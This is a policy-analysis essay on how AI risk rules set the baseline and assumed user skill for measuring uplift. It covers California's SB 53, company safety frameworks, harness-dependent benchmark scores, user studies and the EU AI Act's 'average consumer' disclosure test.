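A rule can let the reference person use any current tool except a specified kind of AI. This avoids the need to work out which tools people had in an earlier year, and it shows what that kind of AI adds to everything else people have now. It can't show whether one model adds anything beyond what another already offers.

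SB 53's exclusion for public information applies only if the information is accessible in "substantially similar form" and "from a source other than a foundation model". The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition sets no minimum size, so a small chatbot from several years ago can qualify even though it falls far short of the computing power that would make it a "frontier model" under the same law.

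The words "substantially similar form" narrow the exclusion further. If a chatbot works out from someone's notes why their experiment failed, each fact in the answer might be in a textbook, but no textbook contains the diagnosis. A company relying on the exclusion would have trouble pointing to a public source in similar form. The exclusion also applies only to information, so it wouldn't cover a model that carried out an attack itself.

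Legislators added the exemption late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The analysis gives the exemption's full wording in its account of the bill, but its summary of the changes mentions only a "publicly available source" and omits the words about foundation models. Those words matter a great deal when the only public source is another AI model.

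Under SB 53, an open-weight chatbot, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, doesn't count as a public source because it is itself a foundation model. If such a chatbot and a company's new frontier model both explain a dangerous laboratory step that no paper or website describes, the law's exclusion for publicly available information doesn't apply, and the company has to consider the risk. The risk may still fall outside the law's definition of "catastrophic risk" for another reason, for instance because it isn't foreseeable or couldn't contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than USD 1 billion in damage.

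Under a current-market baseline, the new model adds almost nothing for someone who already runs the open-weight chatbot. It may still add something for a novice who can open a website but can't install that chatbot. Calling a tool "available" obscures this difference unless the baseline also describes the person's skill and equipment.

If somebody copies the open-weight chatbot's explanation onto a public forum, the information becomes accessible from a website. The company could argue that a website isn't a foundation model, whoever or whatever wrote its text. A regulator could answer that the legislature can hardly have wanted AI output to become public knowledge just because someone pasted it somewhere. The company has the better argument from the wording, since the statute refers to where people can find the information and not to how it originated. On that reading, the SB 53 baseline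 rises every time people publish a chatbot's answers, without any change in the law.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update certain definitions in the law. AGORA's text lists "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "foundation model" or the exclusion.

Other documents exclude other kinds of AI. According to the comparison by Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold specifies a baseline "without generative AI", meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. The table below applies the different wordings to five sources a person might use in 2026. The answers are interpretations, and lawyers could dispute several of them.

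| Does this source count as part of the baseline? | Tools of 2021 | No foundation models | No generative AI | Current market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific paper from 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| AI answer in a search engine | No | No | No | Yes |
| Forum post copied from a chatbot in 2025 | No | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Open-weight chatbot released in 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |

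Excluding foundation models from the baseline stops one developer from excusing its model by pointing to another developer's. Critics can fairly object that this makes a company answer for risks it can't reduce, since people who have downloaded another company's open-weight chatbot will still have it. The objection is weaker against SB 53 than it would be against a ban, because the law mainly requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, follow them and report on risks. If its baseline covers too many risks, the usual result is an unnecessary assessment. A rule that used the same baseline to block releases could keep a useful model from the public without making anyone safer.

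### Everything now on the market

Under a current-market baseline, the reference person has whatever tools are available on the day of the comparison. This baseline shows the marginal risk, which is the risk that this particular release would add, but small additions can go unnoticed as they accumulate (the "boiling frog" problem).

Company documents often imply this baseline without giving a date. For example, in the phrase uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", "tools" could include rival chatbots, but a company could also read it as covering only search engines and scientific software. OpenAI similarly describes the lowest cybersecurity tier in its governance framework as help equivalent to "publicly available resources". If those resources include AI models, the level of help that counts as equivalent rises whenever another developer releases a strong model.

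The word "existing" can have the same effect. In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks. Suppose a model released in spring automates a kind of attack that used to take skilled people weeks. By autumn that bottleneck is gone, so a second model with the same ability wouldn't remove an existing one. OpenAI largely avoids this absurd result by describing what the model itself must be able to automate, which doesn't depend on what is already on sale.

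Anterola and colleagues class OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds as based on capability, with no comparison specified, and Google DeepMind's as based on uplift. They point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the capability approach to the Astra model. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI didn't need to decide which tools an attacker would otherwise have had, but such a finding can't show how much worse off the public would be if the model were released.

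"On the market" also covers very different degrees of access. A company may offer a model to anyone with a credit card, to a few vetted customers, or as a free download. Anterola and colleagues include a multiplier for each kind of release in their harm estimates. They set access through a public API at 1. Restricted access scores below 1, while open weights can score above 1 because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. A baseline could similarly count a tool only if the reference person could realistically get access to it. This would exclude a tool that only ten approved security firms can use, even though it is on the market in some sense.

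Comparisons with competitors can also weaken safety standards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could let standards fall across the industry over time. If each company uses the others' releases as its baseline, all of them can truthfully report a small marginal risk.

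### One AI tool allowed and another barred

A baseline can allow AI for one part of a task and bar it for another, as *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does. The benchmark measures "experimental research taste", the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

One study recruited 24 human experts to work on eight AI research problems. An expert, or the model under evaluation, decided which experiments to run and described them in general terms. A separate AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. The experts and the models had the same coding agent and the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and 120 hours overall. The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

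The rule suits the question because giving everyone the same coder removes most of the difference in programming while keeping the difference in judgement. If the experts had written their own code, a model could have beaten them by programming faster. If they had used a chatbot to plan experiments, the comparison would have been partly between one model and another.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached comparable scores 2.3 times as efficiently as the expert baseline, measured in computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This compares AI with people, so it doesn't measure uplift, which is how much Opus 5.5 would add to a research team in 2026, where a scientist who is stuck can ask a chatbot what to try next. An expert with Opus 5.5 might do better than either alone, or might do no better than the model.

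Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the multiplier depends on the coder, the experts' skill, the tasks and the computing budget. For part of their calculation, they give the human baseline the same "release date" as Opus 4.8. This is sensible, because the same experts with a coding agent from 2023 would have lost more of their computing time to broken experiments, and their baseline would have been lower.

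The rule, as stated, forbids AI help with designing experiments and interpreting results, but the boundary isn't perfectly sharp. The coding agent writes a report on each experiment, and a clear report makes the results easier to interpret. The experts also have internet access, and a search for the best way to train a small model may bring up an AI answer. This is the problem of the contaminated control arm again, except that here a written rule forbids the help. The experts were paid to review the literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and the rule doesn't make clear whether they could use a chatbot to summarise papers.

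Someone writing a similar rule could list the permitted AI tools by name and version, and state whether the person may use them at each stage of the work. "No AI assistance" is too vague because search engines, code editors and word processors all include AI features.

### Whether AI belongs among the reference tools

The argument for leaving AI out starts from the total danger to the public:

1. How much harm people can do depends on everything they can now use, whoever made it.
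2. Several models can each add a little to people's abilities and add a lot between them.
3. A baseline without AI includes all of those additions, while a baseline with AI includes only the latest.
4. A rule meant to limit the total danger should therefore compare people with AI to people without it.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the third is arithmetic. The conclusion is less certain, because rules usually apply to one company and one release. A mediocre new chatbot could far exceed a baseline that assumes no AI tools by matching what older chatbots already do, and its developer would need safeguards even though the release had not changed what people could do.

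Anthropic has met a related difficulty with its higher biological threshold. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that, if the wording is taken literally, "many models already" give significant help to the people the threshold describes. Anthropic added that this reading doesn't match the risks it is concerned about. A threshold that many models cross may still be a good reason for all of them to have basic safeguards, but it is of little use for deciding which new release needs more.

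The argument for including AI starts from the decision the company has to make:

1. The company is deciding whether to release this model.
2. It should judge the decision by the difference the release would make.
3. If it holds the model back, people will go on using the tools they already have.
4. It should therefore compare people using the new model with people using those tools.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise. That premise is true of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but it is less certain for a rival's online service, because the rival may add safeguards or withdraw the model. Releasing a powerful model may also encourage rivals to release theirs, in which case the release makes more difference than a comparison with today's tools suggests.

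The premise is weakest for the company's own earlier models, which it can usually restrict or switch off. In the earlier example, last year's chatbot raised success from 10% to 22%, and the new model raises it further to 27%. If the chatbot is an open-weight model from another developer, holding back the new model would prevent only the last 5 percentage points of that rise, so 5 points is a fair measure of what the release adds. If the company runs the chatbot as an online service, it could prevent the whole 17-point rise by withdrawing the chatbot and not releasing the new model. It would then be hard to justify counting only the last 5 points just because the company had released the chatbot a year earlier.

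## How skilfully the reference person is assumed to use the tools

Two people using the same chatbot can get very different help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, describe two people who sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

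Besides the wording of a request, several other things affect what a person gets out of a model:

- the prompt as a whole, including any facts and documents the person supplies
- the harness, meaning the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions
- the running budget, meaning the computing, time and money the person spends on a task, including repeated attempts
- further training on chosen examples, if the person has enough access to the model to do it.

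Researchers call work on these things "elicitation", because it draws out what a model can do. A baseline that specifies a chatbot but not how much elicitation the person does could describe a wide range of results.

### Three levels of skill

A baseline can assume one of three levels:

- Default use: the person opens the product as the company supplies it, asks in everyday words and accepts one of the first answers.
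- Competent use: the person follows methods that anyone can look up, such as choosing a suitable model, supplying the relevant documents, using a ready-made agent and checking the answer.
- Best attainable use: a determined person or group, with a stated amount of time, money and expertise, gets as much as possible out of the model. This may take a custom harness, many attempts or further training.

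These levels describe what people do on a particular task. A programmer may be a competent user of coding agents at work and a default user when asking about a rash at home.

Uplift is only meaningful if the old and new tools are compared at the same level. The earlier invented figures gave a success rate of 22% with last year's chatbot and 27% with a new model. Suppose those are the rates for default use, and add invented rates for the other two levels:

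| Level of skill | Last year's chatbot | New model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default use | 22% | 27% | 5 points |
| Competent use | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Best attainable use | 38% | 52% | 14 points |

If a company spent weeks getting the best out of the new model but gave the control arm last year's chatbot without any advice, it would compare 52% with 22% and report an uplift of 30 points. More than half of that uplift would come from the extra skill. If it instead compared default use of the new model with competent use of the old one, the new model would look 3 points worse.

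### Whose skill evaluators have to match

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires evaluations to approximate the "high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Evaluators use the most capable settings, the best available harnesses, and a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions on safety grounds. The effort also depends on how much access outsiders will have. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, for example, its evaluators should try fine-tuning (further training) because outsiders could do the same.

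The novice in OpenAI's biological threshold may not know how to build a good harness, but could use one if somebody else has published it. Since OpenAI wants to estimate what the adversary in its threat model could extract, testing with the best available harness makes sense even when that adversary has little skill.

OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model, because harnesses and other techniques keep improving. It promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed, but the rule doesn't specify how much room to leave for future improvement.

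The European Commission's Code of Practice sets a similarly high standard. It defines model elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Propensities are a model's tendencies, and affordances are what its set-up allows it to do. This work is meant to accurately measure the full range of these that people could probably attain.

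Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluators to use at least state-of-the-art techniques, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Evaluators must also, at a minimum, match

- the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario they are examining
- the expected use context, such as the harness and tools in products that the company plans to build on the model.

Evaluators don't have to write prompts like an average user under either requirement. The expected use context requirement covers ordinary customers, but mainly by accounting for the software they will have. If a company plans to sell a model inside a coding agent, its evaluators can't test only the bare model. This requirement is especially useful for risks that don't involve a malicious user, such as an agent escaping human control during routine work.

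The provider writes the risk scenarios, so it has considerable freedom to decide who the misuse actors are. Appendix 3 gives no team size or budget for them, whereas the Code's security rules specify ten professionals and EUR 1 million.

The Code is more specific about the evaluators. They might have a PhD in a relevant field or three years of relevant work experience, and they should have at least 20 business days for most evaluations. They also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower the scores. Few ordinary users could match this level of expertise and resources. However, the Code allows lighter tests between full assessments, which don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3.

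### One model with two harnesses

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of two-dimensional puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness.

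The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differed mainly in memory. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the Standard harness is a minimal interface that treats every company's models alike, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long.

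OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this helps, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

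The two famous Astra scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each setting (costs are rounded here to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
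| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, a gap of about 36 points. Effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the adapter. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did 34 points better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. ARC Prize doesn't average scores over several runs, so differences of one or two points between the adapter's results may be due to chance.

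Higher spending didn't lead to a better score either. With the Standard harness, the best result was also the cheapest. All 12 results cost more than $10,000, the limit per run in the testing policy that ARC Prize had online in November 2026, so holding runs to that limit could have changed the scores.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the 99.9% figure. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. When both use retained reasoning and compaction, Astra scores roughly 99% and Sol roughly 38%, although those scores come from different sets of games and OpenAI measured Sol's itself. Astra is far ahead either way, so the harness can't explain the whole improvement.

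### Which score fits an ordinary developer

The Provider Adapter score is the better guide for a developer who works in Codex, because Codex, like ChatGPT, uses retained reasoning and compaction automatically. People who build their own software on OpenAI's models can turn on the same features, as OpenAI recommends. For them, the score represents competent use with public methods.

The Standard score may be closer to what a developer gets if their software sends requests to several companies' models through one generic interface. Developers can easily end up in this position without realising it. OpenAI mentions that a benchmark's evaluators had earlier used a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning. If professional evaluators can miss this, some ordinary developers surely do too.

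The adapter is a fair test of what developers can get, even though OpenAI has an interest in the higher score. It uses general features that work on any long task. A harness built for one task, by contrast, can contain its builder's solution to that task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% in an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% score would be a poor guide to what a developer could do on a new project.

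ARC Prize designed the Standard harness for comparing the models themselves, so the Standard score is the right one for that purpose. Neither score measures a developer's performance, because no developer explained the task to Astra or checked its work.

### What ordinary users get from a capable model

Bean and colleagues measured how much of a model's ability people benefit from when they use it. They gave medical scenarios to 1,298 UK adults, in groups that each resembled the national population, and asked them to respond as though they were at home. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

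When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models' success fell in two stages:

| Relevant condition identified | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model at some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
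| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop came partly from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out part of what the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The second drop came after a model had suggested a relevant condition. The models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones.

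The control arm's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a model, so the measured uplift was negative. When choosing what to do, the models alone were right in 56.3% of cases. Participants using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, and the control arm did about as well as those participants.

These were older models, and newer ones may ask better questions or give clearer advice. The participants were also reading about invented patients, so they couldn't check how they felt when the model asked a question. Even so, the study is good evidence against treating a model's own score as an estimate of what its users can do. Simulated users weren't a good substitute for the participants. They did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted where real people would struggle.

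In biology, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also found that novices with models did worse than the models alone on many benchmarks, perhaps partly because they relied on the models too little. They still outperformed novices without models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) suggests that both the models' capabilities and the participants' skill in using them limited the results.

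### Why a rare success can matter

These results could suggest that regulators should test models with typical users, since typical users are the ones who will mostly be using them. For deliberate misuse, this can badly underestimate the danger. If N people each make one attempt, each has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

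If 1,000 people attempt something catastrophic and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). A trial with 100 similar people would probably not reveal the danger, because there is about a 90% chance that none of them would succeed.

A small uplift per person can also add up to a large change in risk. If each person's chance of success without the model were 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success among 1,000 people would be about 10%. If the model raised each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. The uplift per person would be only 0.09 percentage points, far below the 15-point threshold in the earlier examples.

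People's chances differ. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 people have no chance of success and ten skilled users have a 10% chance each. The average is still 1 in 1,000, and the chance of at least one success is about 65%, but a test of the median user would find no risk.

N in this calculation is the number of people who make a serious attempt, which may be a tiny fraction of a model's users. If only ten people try, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%, however many people use the model for other purposes. The EU Code accordingly lists both the number of users and the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" as possible sources of risk.

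Attempts may also not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model's advice contains an error that makes everyone fail, and that otherwise each person has a 1 in 500 chance of succeeding. The average chance per person is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one success among 1,000 people falls from 63% to about 43%. If people learn from each other's failures, later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

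### When to assume typical use and when to assume the upper tail

The upper tail is the small group of people who get the most out of a tool. A rule about deliberate, catastrophic misuse should focus on them, because one success may be enough to cause the harm. OpenAI did this when it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity based on what the model can do "with the right tools and access", not on what a typical subscriber does with it. For frequent, less serious misuse such as petty fraud, the average success rate matters more, because the total harm depends on how many attempts succeed.

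Baselines for consumer protection and claims about benefits should assume typical use. If a company advertised a medical chatbot as identifying 95% of conditions because the model did so without a user involved, customers like those in the study by Bean and colleagues would be badly misled. A government that bought the chatbot to relieve pressure on doctors would also be disappointed.

Estimates of accident risk should also assume typical use, but that has to include careless and confused people as well as the median user. Suppose 1 million people ask a chatbot about their symptoms and 0.1% come to harm by following bad advice. Then 1,000 people are harmed, even though the median user is fine. Testing the chatbot with an expert who supplied every symptom and noticed every mistake would make it look safer than it is.

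Critics of upper-tail testing argue that it exaggerates everyday risk, because evaluators remove refusals, choose the best harness and spend weeks on a task that nearly every real user would skip or quickly abandon. If officials assume the public can do the same, they may demand safeguards that stop biology students from getting help with ordinary coursework.

An upper-tail test is meant to measure what a capable attacker could do, and a low success rate among ordinary users doesn't show that. The criticism is right about how people can misread these results. Estimating the actual risk also requires considering how many such attackers there are and how well the safeguards would stop them. OpenAI covers what a model can do and how well its safeguards work in separate reports.

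The criticism is stronger when the attacker's assumed resources have no limit. With enough specialists, money and further training, a group could make almost any model useful for something dangerous, though such a group might hardly need the model. An upper-tail baseline should therefore state the team's size, expertise, budget, time and access to the model. It should also give the comparison group the same resources without the model, so that the test measures only what the model adds.

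## The average consumer in European rules on AI disclosure

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers don't need to give notice if this is already obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and the context of use.

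The exception sets a reference baseline for recognising AI. It applies when a hypothetical person would find it obvious that the other party is an AI. The article doesn't mention tools, so this person presumably relies on what they can see and hear rather than on detection software. As with uplift, a more capable reference person means fewer duties for the company, because the company doesn't have to give notice when that person would easily recognise the AI.

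A provider that wrongly relies on the exception risks a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

### How the Commission constructs the average person

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), released on 20 July, give the fullest account of the "average consumer", a concept the Commission borrows from EU consumer law. The Commission expects the provider to demonstrate that the exception applies. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

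The provider first identifies the audience, which includes the people the system is for and anyone else reasonably likely to use it. It then considers how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is, taking into account their familiarity with AI and relevant social, cultural and linguistic factors. The provider has to expect less of the average member if children, older people or people with disabilities are likely to be in the audience, and may expect more if only professionals can use the system.

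The provider then asks whether this person would recognise the AI. Visible mechanical parts make a robot easier to recognise, while a human-sounding voice, a profile picture of a person or a highly personalised conversation makes an AI system harder to recognise. The Commission wants to limit the exception to cases where the average person has "almost no doubt left".

Its examples show how strict this is:

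| AI system | Notice needed? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding chatbot available only to professional developers | No | They don't expect a human and easily recognise AI suggestions |
| Internal assistant for trained, AI-literate staff | No | They know that they are using AI |
| Diagnostic assistant for trained health professionals | No | Only specialists use it |
| AI in a home appliance | No | It only helps to operate the appliance |
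| Character in a single-player video game | No | No other person can take part, and all users can tell |
| Robot pet that closely resembles a real animal | Yes | Its behaviour and appearance create doubt |
| Realistic avatar in virtual reality | Yes | Children and others may take it for a person |
| Helpdesk chatbot | Yes | Customers may think that a person wrote the replies |

The coding example covers fewer products than it may seem to, because many people in sales and legal work now use coding agents, as OpenAI's figures for Codex show. A provider that sells an agent to the public therefore can't claim that its users are all professional developers.

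### When the average member isn't enough

Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are adults who recognise it as an AI 98% of the time, and the other 100 are children who recognise it 60% of the time. Overall, users recognise it about 94% of the time, so an average member of the audience would probably pass the test.

The Commission writes that a provider can't rely on the exception if its system is open to the public, including vulnerable people for whom the system's nature is less obvious. The provider would still need to give notice. For public products, then, the people who are easiest to mislead matter more than the average user.

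The exempt products in the table are consistent with this. The Commission exempts a video-game character only if its nature is obvious to every user, including vulnerable ones. It sets no similar condition for home appliances, but few people of any age would mistake a talking appliance for a person.

### Why knowing about chatbots isn't enough

The Commission's position is that people still need to be told when they are interacting with an AI system, even if everybody has heard of chatbots. Knowing that AI systems exist doesn't mean that someone will recognise one in a particular conversation.

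For example, a customer might know that half of all online helpdesks use AI. She opens a chat with "Sam", who has a friendly photograph and writes a reply that could equally well have come from a person or a chatbot. If she guesses which one Sam is, she still has a 50% chance of being right. She has a reason to wonder about Sam, but she can't work out the answer from her general knowledge.

Studies of recognition can confuse suspicion with skill for the same reason. In an invented experiment, 500 adults chat with an AI and 500 chat with a human, and all of them then say which they think it was:

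| | Said "AI" | Said "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatted with an AI | 450 | 50 |
| Chatted with a human | 300 | 200 |

Of the people who chatted with the AI, 90% identified it correctly, but 60% of those who chatted with a human also said "AI". Only 450 of the 750 people who said "AI" (60%) were right. A provider that published only the 90% figure would make its chatbot look much easier to recognise than it was.

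Researchers don't have to warn participants about the AI in experiments that test whether people can recognise it. The Commission exempts, for example, a study of whether people can tell AI from humans in spoken conversation, as long as the system is used only for scientific research. A separate exclusion covers testing before a product goes on the market, but not in real-world conditions, so a company can't use it to try an undisclosed chatbot on its customers.

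The Commission also writes that people find it increasingly hard to tell whether they are dealing with an AI, because of avatars, online anonymity and human-like writing. The claim is plausible, but the Commission gives no figures. Measuring how often people mistake an AI for a human, and a human for an AI, would make it easier to judge how strict the exception needs to be.

Its advice on the wording of notices also assumes little of users. It isn't enough to call a chatbot an "assistant", put a general banner about AI on the website, include a line in the terms and conditions, or state that the system "uses LLMs". The last example implies that a reasonably well-informed person doesn't have to know what an LLM is.

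One clear notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions and health advice. A system must also disclose that it is an AI if someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused about it. People who see notices constantly stop noticing them, which the Commission calls "banner blindness". This is a good reason to have some exception for cases where people can obviously tell they are dealing with an AI.

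### The egg case behind the standard

The average consumer became an explicit test in the Court of Justice's *Case C-210/96* (1998), usually called Gut Springenheide after the company involved. The dispute concerned eggs sold in packs labelled "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs". The six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed mix. A German appeal court found that the description could mislead a significant proportion of consumers into thinking that the hens ate nothing else and that the eggs had special qualities. The company objected that the court had no expert opinion to prove this.

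Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked whether judges had to find out what consumers actually expected, for instance with a representative survey, or could apply an objective idea of a purchaser. If actual expectations mattered, it also asked whether there was a percentage of consumers that would be enough.

The Court of Justice told national judges to consider the "presumed expectations" of an average consumer who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. A judge who finds a case particularly difficult may order a survey or an expert report "as guidance". The Court left it to national courts and national law to set a percentage. It later took the same approach to a product name in Case C-220/98, where a survey could serve "for the purposes of clarification", according to the legal research service Lexploria.

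Lawmakers adopted this approach in *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), the EU's law on unfair commercial practices. According to recital 18 of its explanatory preamble, the average consumer test is "not a statistical test", and national courts and authorities must use their own judgement. The standard therefore describes what the law may reasonably expect of people as well as what they usually do.

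If a survey had found that 30% of shoppers thought the hens ate only the six cereals, the judge would still have had to decide whether a reasonably observant shopper would have thought so, and whether 30% was enough to justify a ban. A chatbot provider with a survey showing that 95% of users recognised its product as AI would have useful evidence but no guarantee of winning.

This approach lets courts decide cases without commissioning a study of every product, but the imagined consumer can differ greatly from real ones. If most people are less observant than a judge thinks reasonable, the "average" consumer will be more capable than the actual average. The risk is probably greater with AI than with eggs. A judge has likely bought eggs many times, and egg boxes change slowly, but the judge's idea of how easy it is to spot a chatbot may come from one on the market two years ago.

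### Compass Banca and the limits of rationality

An Italian court challenged the standard more directly in a case about Compass Banca, a bank that offered customers unrelated insurance when they signed for a loan. The insurance was optional, but Italy's competition authority argued that the presentation made it look like part of a single offer, an example of framing bias. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) explains that the authority fined the bank EUR 4.7 million, and that the court asked whether the definition of the average consumer should reflect research on the limits of human rationality.

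In November 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the average consumer standard could already take account of cognitive biases. But a bias alone doesn't make a commercial practice unfair. As Hinrichs and De Hert describe the ruling, it must be "duly established" that the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the judgment, selling a loan and insurance together wasn't automatically unfair, even if it was likely to create a framing bias.

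If courts follow this reasoning under Article 50(1), they could accept that a reasonable person tends to treat fluent, friendly writing as human. They could also consider how much attention people pay. Hinrichs and De Hert point to an earlier trademark case in which the Court recognised that attention varies with the type of product. Someone asking a helpdesk about a late parcel, for example, may not read the replies closely.

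In an unfair-practices case like Compass Banca, weak evidence about how consumers behave helps the trader. But under the Commission's reading of Article 50(1), the provider has to show that the interaction is obviously with an AI, so weak evidence counts against the provider.

The Commission's treatment of vulnerable people also seems to go further than the consumer law it draws on. Under recital 19 of the directive, courts judge a practice by its effect on an average member of a vulnerable group only when that group's behaviour is likely to change and the trader could reasonably foresee this. Hinrichs and De Hert add that a practice isn't unfair if it materially distorts only the behaviour of people less circumspect than average. A chatbot provider could therefore argue that the Commission has replaced the reasonably well-informed person in Article 50(1) with someone less capable.

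The Commission can reply that the AI Act has its own aims and that recital 132 calls for attention to people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The provider's argument is closer to the article's wording, though the Commission's better fits its purpose. The Court of Justice would have to settle the dispute, which a cautious provider could avoid with a one-line notice.

### A different audience for deepfakes

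Article 50(4) requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to label deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI that resembles something that exists, such as a person or a place, and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition does not require that person to be well-informed or observant.

The Commission tells deployers deciding whether content is a deepfake to consider the different groups in the foreseeable audience rather than a hypothetical average person. It says content may count as a deepfake even if it would deceive only some of these groups, such as children, older people or people who know little about AI.

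In a hypothetical audience of 900 adults and 100 children, 95% of the adults and 40% of the children realise that a video is AI-generated. That is 895 of the 1,000 people, so the average viewer isn't deceived. The video may still count as a deepfake because it deceives 60 of the children. The Commission doesn't specify how large the deceived group has to be.

Two of its examples contrast uses of AI within one company. An internal AI assistant for trained staff needs no notice, but a video in which a realistic avatar of the chief executive congratulates employees is a deepfake. Even if most of those employees know a great deal about AI, the video can still convince some of them that their boss recorded it.

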